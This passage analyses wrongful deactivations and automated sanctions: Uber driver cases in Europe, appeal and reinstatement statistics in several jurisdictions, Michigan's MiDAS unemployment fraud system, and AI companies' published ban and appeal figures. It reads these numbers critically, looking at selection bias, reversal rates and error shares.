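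The rulings do not show how often any of this happened, since even a low error rate could have produced four plaintiffs. Drivers who sue in a foreign country with a union's help are also even less typical than people who fill in an appeal form.

The results can't be treated as an error rate either. Nine of the ten drivers in the two deactivation cases won, counting the default judgment, but six won because Uber did not appear in court and three because it could not substantiate its review. None of the nine won by proving that he had not committed fraud.

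The finding about Uber's procedure probably applies more widely than the four drivers' outcomes do, because the Kraków team presumably handled many other drivers under the same protocols. But Uber interviewed one of the four, so its practice varied, and the share of reviews that were symbolic is unknown.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

A British case might have produced evidence about how often errors occur. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, had to take selfies for the app, which used Microsoft's facial recognition to compare them with his stored photograph. In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform, citing continued mismatches. He brought a race discrimination claim in an employment tribunal, with support from the ADCU and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator.

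Uber tried and failed to have the tribunal throw out the claim. The two sides settled in March 2024, months before the full hearing, and Manjang received a payment. By then he was working for Uber Eats again. Uber denied that automated facial verification had caused his temporary loss of access and said its checks included human review.

The Amsterdam drivers challenged how Uber had made its decisions, whereas Manjang alleged that the software worked less well for Black couriers like him. Proving indirect discrimination requires showing that a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, so the tribunal would probably have wanted to know how often the checks failed for Black couriers and for others.

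Small differences in error rates could matter a great deal because couriers have to pass the check repeatedly. Suppose the software wrongly rejects one genuine selfie in 1,000 and a courier takes 250 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful mismatch in a year is about 22 percent. If the software wrongly rejects one in 100 for another group, that chance rises to about 92 percent. Requiring several failures before removing anyone would protect the first group fairly well but the second much less, especially since software that misreads a face once is likely to misread it again.

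The case settled before any tribunal ruled on the technology, so it does not establish that the checks were discriminatory. Uber also never had to defend its account of human review at a full hearing.

### The 2026 fine

The biggest decision on automated deactivation since then came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions the company made about European drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

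The authority's findings cover a different stage of the process from the Amsterdam judgments. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human was involved when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. The three drivers who won on appeal had lost their accounts permanently for fraud, and Uber said that two employees had approved each deactivation.

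Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. If that's right, a person was involved before any driver was permanently deactivated, but a driver could still lose income during a suspension before anyone had reviewed the accusation. A suspension that Uber lifts after a few days might never appear in its statistics as a reversal.

Uber told Reuters that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and cited this as a reason the fine was disproportionate. The figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out fraud suspensions. It also doesn't show how many of the deactivations were mistakes. The authority has not published how many drivers were affected, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

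More litigation is likely. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* describes a separate collective claim that also relies on Article 22 but concerns how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the proposal would not bar a company from deciding by automated means alone just because a human could make the decision. Draft guidance from the Dutch authority would require reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when warranted. If the Commission's proposal became law, companies could find it easier to defend a deactivation without showing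 that anyone had reviewed it, and courts would have less reason to ask for the kind of evidence that Uber failed to produce in Amsterdam.

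## Reinstatement of gig workers where the law gives a right to appeal

The Amsterdam drivers had to sue before anyone outside Uber examined how it had reviewed their cases. Several governments have since given gig workers a cheaper way to challenge a deactivation, through the company's own appeal process, a union-run centre or a workplace tribunal. Published reinstatement rates range from 2 to 90 percent. The lowest and highest both come from New York City, and they differ largely because each source found its drivers in a different way.

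### Seattle's appeal centre

In July 2021, Seattle became the first place in the United States to give ride-hailing drivers a legal right to challenge a deactivation through arbitration. Drivers Union, a Teamsters affiliate, ran a centre that represented them. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) analysed about 1,400 of the centre's cases up to January 2023. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80 percent of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back, after a median of 111 days off the app.

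Over half the cases concerned what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired licence, a scanned document where the company wanted the original, or a false finding in an automated background check. Only some of these are mistakes. A false background finding is an error, but a driver who goes back to work after renewing an expired licence was rightly blocked in the meantime, and Uber says regulations require it to block the account. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* lists background checks as the most common cause of unwarranted deactivation in the centre's early months. One typical problem was an accident that appeared on a driver's record even though the driver was not at fault.

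The other 44 percent or so involved safety, including passenger complaints and reports of reckless driving. If the 80 percent applies to all the cases, many of these drivers must have returned too. Even if every driver with a minor issue got back on the app, they would account for only 56 of the 80 points. The other 24 would have to come from the safety cases, so at least about 55 percent of those drivers (24 ÷ 44) returned.

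Some reinstated drivers had done nothing wrong. Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for nearly ten years, said that two drunk passengers attacked him after he pulled over so that one could vomit. He drove off and they called the police, who soon dropped the case. Uber deactivated him anyway and did not answer his inquiries until six months later, with the centre's help. Restoring his account took about five more months. But a company may also reinstate a driver because it cannot prove a complaint, without finding the complaint false.

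The researchers found that drivers of color lost their accounts about as often as white drivers but got them back more often. They concluded that the companies were deactivating drivers of color more often for problems that were easy to resolve. This may be right, but a difference in who came to the centre could produce the same result. The researchers say that the companies' call centres are hard to use for immigrants who don't speak English as a first language. If white drivers with an expired licence sorted it out by phone while immigrant drivers needed the union, the union would have seen more of the easy cases among drivers of color. Lyft similarly objected that the study ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review.

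A statewide centre, also run by Drivers Union, has since taken over. Washington State requires every ride-hailing company to agree on an appeal process with the centre, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023). Drivers can appeal only if the company has blocked them for at least three consecutive days, the department says, so the figures leave out shorter suspensions, even unjustified ones.

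The union said in October 2025 that it had helped nearly 2,000 unfairly deactivated drivers return to work over the previous year, according to The Stand's *Drivers Union celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025). The union did not say how many drivers had asked for help. The success rate would be about 90 percent if 2,200 drivers had asked, but about 20 percent if 10,000 had.

### Two opposite figures from New York

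Uber has had a driver appeal panel in New York since 2016, set up with the Independent Drivers Guild, an organisation that Uber partly funds. Engadget's *Former Uber drivers can appeal bans in New York City* (2016) describes a panel of five drivers, chosen jointly by Uber and the Guild, who could reverse deactivations for things like excessive cancellations. Drivers with very low ratings and those facing criminal allegations could not appeal. Uber (2020) later said that most deactivations would be eligible, but it still decided eligibility case by case. A panel that hears only the cases the company allows will probably have a higher reversal rate than one that hears every case.

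The Guild says its process got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in 2024, or 90 percent of the cases it opened. A survey published in October 2025 by the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, found almost the opposite. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reports that 95 percent of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, and *NYC App-Based Drivers* (Wishnia) gives a figure of 98 percent for the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. About ten of these 240 appeals had succeeded.

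Both sets of figures could be accurate. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which campaigns against the companies' deactivation practices, collected the surveys from deactivated drivers. Drivers who are back at work have much less reason to respond. Suppose 1,000 drivers appeal and 900 win. If half of the 100 who lose respond, but only three of the 900 who win, 94 percent of respondents will still be deactivated, even though 90 percent of appeals succeeded.

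Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2 percent of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, which Wishnia works out at about 1,500 people. That pace would give about 3,000 a year, fewer than the 4,000 reinstatements the Guild claims for 2024. Unless Uber permanently deactivated many more drivers in 2024, the Guild's count must include other kinds of cases. Uber told Wishnia that it could not confirm the Guild's figure and that the Guild also submits cases more than a year old. A Guild spokesperson said that companies often deactivate drivers "permanently" over late vehicle inspections or missing licence paperwork, and let them back once they fix it.

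Neither figure measures mistakes well. The survey is more useful for showing how the companies treat drivers before an appeal. About 70 percent of drivers deactivated by Uber and 76 percent of those deactivated by Lyft reported getting no prior notice. Among drivers deactivated over customer complaints, 42 percent at Uber and 33 percent at Lyft said nobody had told them when the incident happened.

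A driver who doesn't know the date cannot look for evidence such as dash-cam footage. The Guild says such evidence can disprove a false accusation, which is otherwise hard to fight. Without it, even a fair reviewer may uphold the deactivation of an innocent driver.

### Surveys of workers elsewhere

The most quoted evidence that deactivations are often wrong comes from *The Gig Trap* (2025), for which Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. Forty said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those 40 said the platform eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate.

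Being cleared is better evidence of a mistake than getting an account back, since the count of cleared drivers should exclude those who only had to renew a document. But "nearly half" of 40 is at most 19 people, and even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The survey also relied on what workers reported, which Human Rights Watch could not check.

Human Rights Watch says its sample was not random. It worked with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, to hire one platform worker in each of Austin, Dallas and Houston as a recruiter. The recruiters posted on social media and handed out flyers in restaurants where couriers pick up food, in supermarkets, and in places where drivers wait for passengers, such as airports. Respondents got a $15 gift card. Of the 1,028 people who opened the survey, 476 answered at least one question, and 127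 remained after Human Rights Watch removed ineligible, fraudulent and outlying responses.

Recruiting workers where they wait for orders mostly reaches people who are still working. A driver whom Uber has permanently removed will not be at the airport unless they now drive for another company. The survey therefore probably includes too many people who won their accounts back, while the New York survey includes too few. Recruiting through a drivers' association could also have attracted people with a grievance, so the size of the overall bias is unclear.

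Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* surveyed 727 US drivers who had had an account deactivated in the previous five years, so its results cannot be used to estimate how common deactivations are. According to Futurism, 85 percent of the drivers had no warning and 15 percent received no reason.

| Place and period | Who the figure covers | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2021–2023 | Drivers the union represented, in a study of about 1,400 cases | About 80% reactivated | Yoon-Hendricks |
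| Washington State, year to October 2025 | Drivers who won; total not given | Nearly 2,000 back at work | The Stand |
| New York City, 2024 | Cases the Guild opened | 90% reinstated | Khafagy |
| New York City, 2025 survey | 154 drivers who appealed to Uber | 5% back on the app | Khafagy |
| New York City, 2025 survey | 86 drivers who appealed to Lyft | 2% back on the app | Wishnia |
| Texas, 2022–2023 | 40 workers who had ever lost an account, whether or not they appealed | Nearly half cleared | Human Rights Watch |

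### Newer rights in Seattle, Australia and the EU

Seattle has had a broader law for app-based workers since January 2025. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, companies must have a deactivation policy reasonably related to safe and efficient operations, warn workers before most deactivations, give them the records behind the decision and run a process for challenging it. A Seattle courier should therefore know much more about the accusation than most drivers in the New York survey did.

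Until 31 May 2027, however, the office can enforce only a limited set of procedural requirements, so its results for this period will not show how many deactivations were unjustified. Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, tried to block the law, but in March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to block it, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

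A legal right to appeal also doesn't guarantee that an appeals process exists. In April 2026, Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber in San Francisco, alleging that the company had never set up the appeals process that California law requires (Wallace, 2026).

Australia went further by letting an outside body decide. Since 26 February 2025, gig workers have been able to ask the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to order a platform to reactivate them. Some claims fail before the tribunal considers whether the deactivation was fair. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), a summary on a workplace law website, describes the case of a former Uber driver who applied over an account he believed the company had closed in June 2026. He later clarified that it had closed in July 2020, and the Commission dismissed the claim because the law does not cover deactivations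 before February 2025.

Fair Work Mate (2026) also describes a claim that the Commission dismissed because the worker had not completed the form, paid the fee or answered its messages. It reports a third case in which an Uber Eats courier claimed that the company had deactivated him in June 2026. The company disputed the date, and both sides agreed that he had not worked on the platform since March 2025.

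If the Commission counted claims like these as defeats for the worker, workers' success rate would be low even if most deactivations were wrongful. The opposite happens at Appeals Centre Europe, where users win by default. A platform that expects to lose can also settle by reactivating the worker before a hearing, so the cases that reach a ruling will tend to be the ones the platform thinks it can win. A fair count would have to separate rulings, settlements and claims that failed on a technicality. One 2026 claim is numbered UDE2026/146, according to Fair Work Mate. If the Commission numbers these claims in order, workers had filed at least 146 that year.

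The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, regulates the original decision as well as the appeal. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows some fully automated decisions. Under Article 11, the worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

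The rule also covers temporary suspensions, which matters because the Dutch authority found that nobody at Uber had been involved in its temporary fraud suspensions. To keep the human decision from becoming a formality, the directive requires platforms to employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. The Amsterdam court had to ask whether Uber's reviewers in Kraków used such authority, and the same question applies to reviewers under the directive. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so useful figures on reinstatements under it are unlikely before late 2027.

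### The companies' case and New York's blocked law

New York City tried to give ride-hailing drivers some of the strongest protection in the United States. Local Law 52 of 2026 would let companies deactivate a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason or when the law required it, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024). Drivers could ask a city agency to investigate, and if it found that the company had wronged them, they would get their accounts back with back pay. The city council passed the law in December 2025 by 40 votes to 7, then overrode a veto by the mayor, Eric Adams. The Guild opposed the law, saying it would undermine the appeal process the Guild had built with Uber.

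In July 2026, a week before New York City's law was due to take effect, federal judge Gregory Woods blocked it while the companies' lawsuits continue. He reasoned that the law protected only a small group of drivers and interfered with the companies' right to police the safety of their platforms (Wiessner, 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law*). Unions and workers' groups have asked a federal appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. The law was still on hold in early November.

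Uber and Lyft said that the law would keep unsafe drivers on the road, including people accused of sexual misconduct. That is a weak objection to the notice period. The normal notice is 14 days, but the law lets companies deactivate a driver immediately for fraud, account sharing or alleged egregious misconduct such as violence or sexual harassment. (Account sharing is a safety problem because the person at the wheel may not have passed the background check.)

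The companies have a better argument about old cases. According to Quartz (2026), the law would have let thousands of drivers deactivated since 2019 seek reinstatement. Wiessner reports that companies might have had to take some back solely because the drivers had not received notice. A company that removed a driver in 2020 had no reason to follow a rule written in 2026, and by now the passenger who complained may be impossible to find.

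A similar dispute has begun over couriers. In October 2026, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop Local Law 34, which would require notice and reasons for deactivations, make deactivation a last resort and create an independent appeals process. The law is due to take effect in January 2027. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) quotes Uber's complaint that explaining fraud decisions would help couriers evade detection. The same argument failed to justify complete secrecy in Amsterdam. Instacart says that even limited details could let a courier identify the customer who reported them.

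Uber's practice in New York suggests that a company can safely share some details of a complaint. Since June 2025 it has notified drivers in the app when a rider complains. Wishnia's example is a message saying that a rider had reported inappropriate personal questions on a particular date. The driver can then give their side on a form. Uber says it developed the process in agreement with women's safety advocates.

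The companies also argue that deactivations are rare and that unnecessary ones would hurt their own business. According to Lebowitz, Instacart deactivated about 5 percent of its New York workers in the past year (around 600 of 12,000), and Amazon's delivery service, Amazon Flex, deactivated about 2.9 percent (around 2,100 of 73,400). Uber's figure is under 2 percent, but it covers only six months and only permanent deactivations. Without the number of appeals and reinstatements, these deactivation rates are not evidence about accuracy.

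Uber Eats' largest known reinstatement came from a settlement with New York City over the city's minimum pay law, not from appeals. The company agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 accounts it had deactivated between December 2023 and September 2024, according to Briefly's *Deactivated accounts are one of gig workers' biggest challenges*. The accounts were to be reactivated automatically, without a case-by-case review of whether each deactivation had been right.

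### Wrongful deactivations and dangerous drivers

A wrongful deactivation can cost a driver most of their income. In the New York survey, ride-hailing was the main source of income for 95 percent of respondents, and 88 percent had bought a car for the job. One said they lost $30,000 on the car and their daughter had to leave college. In Texas, 44 of Human Rights Watch's 127 respondents could not have covered a $400 emergency. But if a platform fails to deactivate a driver who assaults passengers, the harm to those passengers can be far worse, and they had no say in the decision.

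How sure a company should be before deactivating someone depends on the ratio of these two costs. Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, H the harm from leaving a guilty driver active and L the harm from removing an innocent one. Deactivating does less expected harm than leaving the account open when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as

p > L / (L + H)

If leaving a guilty driver active is 19 times as harmful as removing an innocent one, a company should remove a driver once the probability of guilt reaches 5 percent. It would then be right to remove drivers who were probably innocent, and most of its deactivations could be mistakes. For a high cancellation rate, leaving a guilty driver active might be only a quarter as harmful as removing an innocent one, and the company should be at least 80 percent sure before it acts. An error share that would be unacceptable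 for cancellations could therefore be acceptable for credible reports of assault, and a single reversal rate that combines the two is a poor guide to either.

The formula also treats L as fixed, although a company can reduce it. Drivers who won their cases in Seattle had lost a median of 111 days of work. A driver cleared after three days would lose about one thirty-seventh as much, and passengers would be just as safe, because the driver would be off the app while the company investigated. Washington State also makes companies compensate wrongly deactivated drivers for lost earnings, based on their previous 12 weeks, which gives companies a reason to decide quickly. For serious accusations, a fast review with back pay seems better than advance notice, which leaves a possibly dangerous driver working.

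Faster review doesn't solve the problem of evidence. Abdella said that passengers might make false reports to get a refund, and their accounts don't go through the same checks as drivers' accounts. Lyft has a strong reason not to make complainants testify at a hearing, since that could force victims of a crime to relive it or see the driver return to work. When it is one person's word against another's, the reviewer has to decide who bears the risk of a wrong decision, and the reversal rate depends heavily on that choice.

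The threat of deactivation can also make work more dangerous. According to Lebowitz, the New York couriers' group Los Deliveristas Unidos says companies use the threat to make workers ride faster and complete more orders. In Seattle, drivers told researchers they had lost accounts over fabricated or retaliatory complaints, and the researchers concluded that fear of deactivation leads drivers to underreport unsafe conditions. If drivers think they may be deactivated for reporting an assault, the company will also hear about fewer violent passengers.

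## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, where past decisions were reviewed again

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Under pressure from Congress and the courts, the agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70 percent of them. Gig companies have never reviewed the deactivations that drivers did not contest.

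### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what workers had told the agency when they claimed benefits, and sent workers a questionnaire if the two did not match. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against one of the state's contractors, describes what happened next.

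Workers who chose to correspond online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. Anyone who missed the deadline received a finding of intentional fraud. Workers who replied could receive the same finding, because certain multiple-choice answers triggered it even if the worker also said the false information was unintentional. The software had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake.

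MiDAS then billed workers for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. A person overpaid by $6,000 could owe $30,000. Workers had 30 days to appeal. After that, the software added interest and intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could take money from the worker's wages.

Even the original mismatch could be false, because employers often reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly across the weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging would show wages of $500 in every week, including the eight on benefits.

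### Which findings the 93 percent covers

The agency resisted a full review at first. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the governor's office said state law prevented it from reopening cases more than a year old, but the US Department of Labor disagreed.

The agency then reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. It upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965, or 93 percent, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in its headline that 93 percent of the state's fraud findings were wrong, and gave a total of 53,633 flagged cases. The agency had reviewed fewer than half of those cases, so the percentage does not describe the total.

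*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the final results, which cover findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | about 70% |

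The 85 percent reversal rate for the 40,195 cases is therefore a better figure for MiDAS's fully automated findings than the 93 percent for the first 22,427. If those first cases were part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest.

The 93 percent figure came from the agency's own review, although many accounts credit it to the state's Auditor General, as a federal appeals court did in 2019. The District Court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* notes that the workers' lawyers had taken the figure from news articles and that the state never produced such an audit report.

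The table doesn't establish that involving staff halved the error share, because the two groups could have contained different kinds of cases. Staff also applied the same decision rules as the software. The division between the groups is itself doubtful. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued, but the computer records marked those steps "batch", the label for automatic changes, and showed them happening within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

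### What counted as a mistake

By May 2017, partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5 percent. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72 percent of the reversed findings had relied on averaged wages, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

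Some of those workers may have worked while claiming benefits, so these reversals resemble default decisions. If all of them had, only about 13 percent of the reviewed findings would have been wrong. But counting all these findings as mistakes seems fairer, because the agency had accused people of lying and imposed penalties of up to 400 percent without evidence of what they had earned in the weeks in question.

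The agency said that in most of the 85 percent of cases that were reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so they could still owe money. Terri Sims of Kalamazoo had collected $6,800 and faced a penalty of $27,000. The agency cancelled the penalty but still tried to recover the $6,800, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

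### How few people appealed

The agency counted 62,784 fraud cases that nobody appealed and 4,955 resolved through appeals, an appeal rate of about 7 percent. It did not publish the outcomes of those appeals. The closest available figure comes from a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges upheld 8 percent of the fraud findings that reached them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92 percent.

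If the 92 percent applies to the 4,955 appeals and each of those outcomes corrected a mistake, the appeals can be combined with the later review.

| | Appealed | Not appealed | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 4,955 | 62,784 | 67,739 |
| Wrong | about 4,560 | about 44,100 | about 48,700 |
| Share wrong | 92% | 70% | 72% |

The 92 percent reversal rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the error share, because wrongly accused people were about four and a half times as likely to appeal as those rightly accused (9.4 against 2.1 percent). Reversals per sanction, at 6.7 percent, gave a correct minimum for the error share, but the true share was more than ten times as high.

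These appeal counts may be too low. In August 2015, the agency took back about 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge and had its own staff check them. Staff upheld 582 of the first 7,328, again 8 percent. The agency's final count has only 4,955 appeals, so it must have counted at least some of these cases elsewhere. If all 8,500 were additional appeals against fraud findings, the appeal rate would be about 18 percent and reversals per sanction about 16 percent, still less than a quarter of the error share. The two 8 percent figures may also include some of the same cases, since the audit covered cases that judges sent back to the agency.

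### Why the others stayed silent

Many of the accused did not know there was anything to appeal. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years. vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, describes some questionnaires that the system never sent and others that it posted to dormant online accounts. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) adds that the agency did not follow up when letters came back undelivered.

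Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the lawsuit its name, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later because she had not replied. She owed $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties, and learned the full amount from her credit report. The agency had emailed her, but she admitted deleting its messages because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency reversed the finding in 2017.

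The questionnaire raised "a question of eligibility" but did not explain what the agency suspected or warn that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. The state's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended redesigning the form so that people would not think a reply was voluntary. The later fraud notice stated a conclusion but gave no facts that people could dispute. It also did not mention that people could appeal late for a good reason, which many needed to do because they learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period.

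Appealing could also be expensive and slow. Michigan Public (2015) reported on a man who spent $2,000 on a lawyer before a judge found no evidence against him. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

The rule that treated a failure to reply as fraud made the appeal figures even less informative. Suppose the software questions 1,000 innocent people, 700 reply and clear themselves, and 300 never see the message. All 300 receive a fraud finding, and they are also the people least likely to see the notice about appealing. All 300 findings would be wrong, yet there might be no appeals. In this kind of system, a low appeal rate is as much a sign that notices are not arriving as that people accept the decision.

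The few appeals showed what was going wrong long before the agency acted. In April 2014, Judge Winston Wheaton threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had correctly reported quitting his job. The judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation. Other judges found that MiDAS could not read documents workers had faxed, or that records from the agency's old computer had disappeared. The agency continued making automated findings for another 15 months after Kester's case. A clerk who read those rulings could have identified the problem, even though the share of findings reversed on appeal would have looked small.

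### The lawsuits and the state's explanation

The state settled one federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in early 2017, agreeing to stop collecting money under the automated findings and to review them. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies. By August 2017, the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

Cahoo and others sued the contractors and several officials for violating their right to due process. In 2021, the District Court ruled that the questionnaires gave people too little notice of the accusation, and it let the claims against two supervisors continue. A federal appeals court dismissed those claims in 2023, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. It held that no clearly established law had forbidden the notices, without deciding whether they were unconstitutional. The court relied partly on the four remaining plaintiffs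 having had several levels of appeal available before the agency took any money. That may be fair to the two supervisors, but it is weak evidence that appeals protected people, since more than four in five of the accused did not use them.

A separate class action in the state courts sought damages. Because of the time limit, it covered only people who had lost money on or after 9 September 2012, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

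The state never fully explained the failure. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that MiDAS had lost data, and a spokesman pointed out that most of the agency's leadership had changed. In its closing statement in August 2017, the agency blamed quarterly wage reports and unintentional overpayments. This accounts for many of the false accusations, but not for the decision to treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. Stephen Geskey, one of the two supervisors, testified that he repeatedly advised against those rules while he worked there.

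### Why MiDAS is an extreme case

MiDAS is a poor guide to how often other automated enforcement is wrong. It presumed intent without any information about it, whereas a classifier that removes posts at least analyzes the post, and makes many of its mistakes on posts that resemble real violations. Raising a threshold would not have helped MiDAS, because the error was in rules the agency had written and approved. Software that applies a sensible rule to complete records could have a far lower error share, as Meta's audits of removed posts suggest.

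Michigan's ratio of errors to reversals does not apply to other systems either. Meta restored 7.6 percent of the Facebook posts it removed in the EU for nudity. If the error rate were ten times the reversal rate, as in Michigan, 76 percent of those removals would have been wrong. Meta's own audit found that about 9 percent of Facebook removals overall were wrong. Facebook users are usually still using the site when a post disappears, and EU law gives them at least six months to complain. Michigan gave people 30 days and often posted the notice to an account they had stopped using.

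## Giving AI agents the power to sanction

Michigan's software followed rules that officials had written, so anyone who read those rules could have found the error in them. Companies are now moving towards systems whose decisions are harder to trace. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that can take several steps on its own, such as searching records or sending messages. An agent with the power to sanction would read the company's rules, gather evidence, decide whether someone had broken a rule and impose the penalty. It might also hear the appeal.

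Older enforcement software only matched or scored content. An agent could read the Portuguese text around a photograph of a breast, ask a driver about a detour, or write to an employer for weekly wage records before accusing a worker of fraud. Many of the mistakes in the earlier cases came from missing information, so agents could well make fewer of them.

But an agent also removes chances for someone else to notice a mistake. With a classifier, engineers set the threshold, a moderator may check the result, and another reviewer may hear the appeal. If one model does all of this, a single misreading of a rule can affect every stage. Several companies already use language models for some of these steps, and Meta's plans for account bans, at least as Constantin describes them, come closest to using them for every step.

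### What AI companies publish about their own bans

AI companies have to police their own users. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its detection and enforcement systems run on versions of its language model, Claude, each set up to detect a particular kind of violation. Anthropic also publishes appeal figures for account bans but doesn't say how many of the bans a person reviewed.

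The latest counts come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The rows for late 2024 and early 2025 come from older versions of that page, published in February 2025 and updated that August (Anthropic, 2025). No AI Lockout, a campaign about account bans, quotes that page's figures for late 2025. The three rates are calculated from the counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Reversals per sanction |
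|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Until the end of 2025, Anthropic reversed about 3 or 4 percent of the bans that people appealed, far below the 22.7 and 38.6 percent that Meta reported for closed Facebook and Instagram accounts in the EU. The rate tripled in the first half of 2026, when bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. At the previous rate, the 398,000 appeals in that period would have produced about 13,000 reversals instead of 42,000.

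Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. The software's error rate may have risen as it banned more people. Reviewers may have become more generous, or the company may have lifted a batch of bans after finding a fault. The mix of bans may also have changed. The 2025 versions of the page mention only violations of the company's Usage Policy, while the 2026 version adds violations of its terms of service and its rules on which regions it serves. Someone wrongly accused of signing up from an unsupported country may be able to disprove it easily, so more such bans could raise the reversal rate even if the software was no less accurate.

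The appeal rate stayed at about 3.5 percent. This makes it less likely that nearly all the additional bans hit throwaway accounts, which would be the most reassuring explanation. Owners of such accounts seldom appeal, so banning more of them should have lowered the rate. The explanation is still possible because spammers can file appeals automatically.

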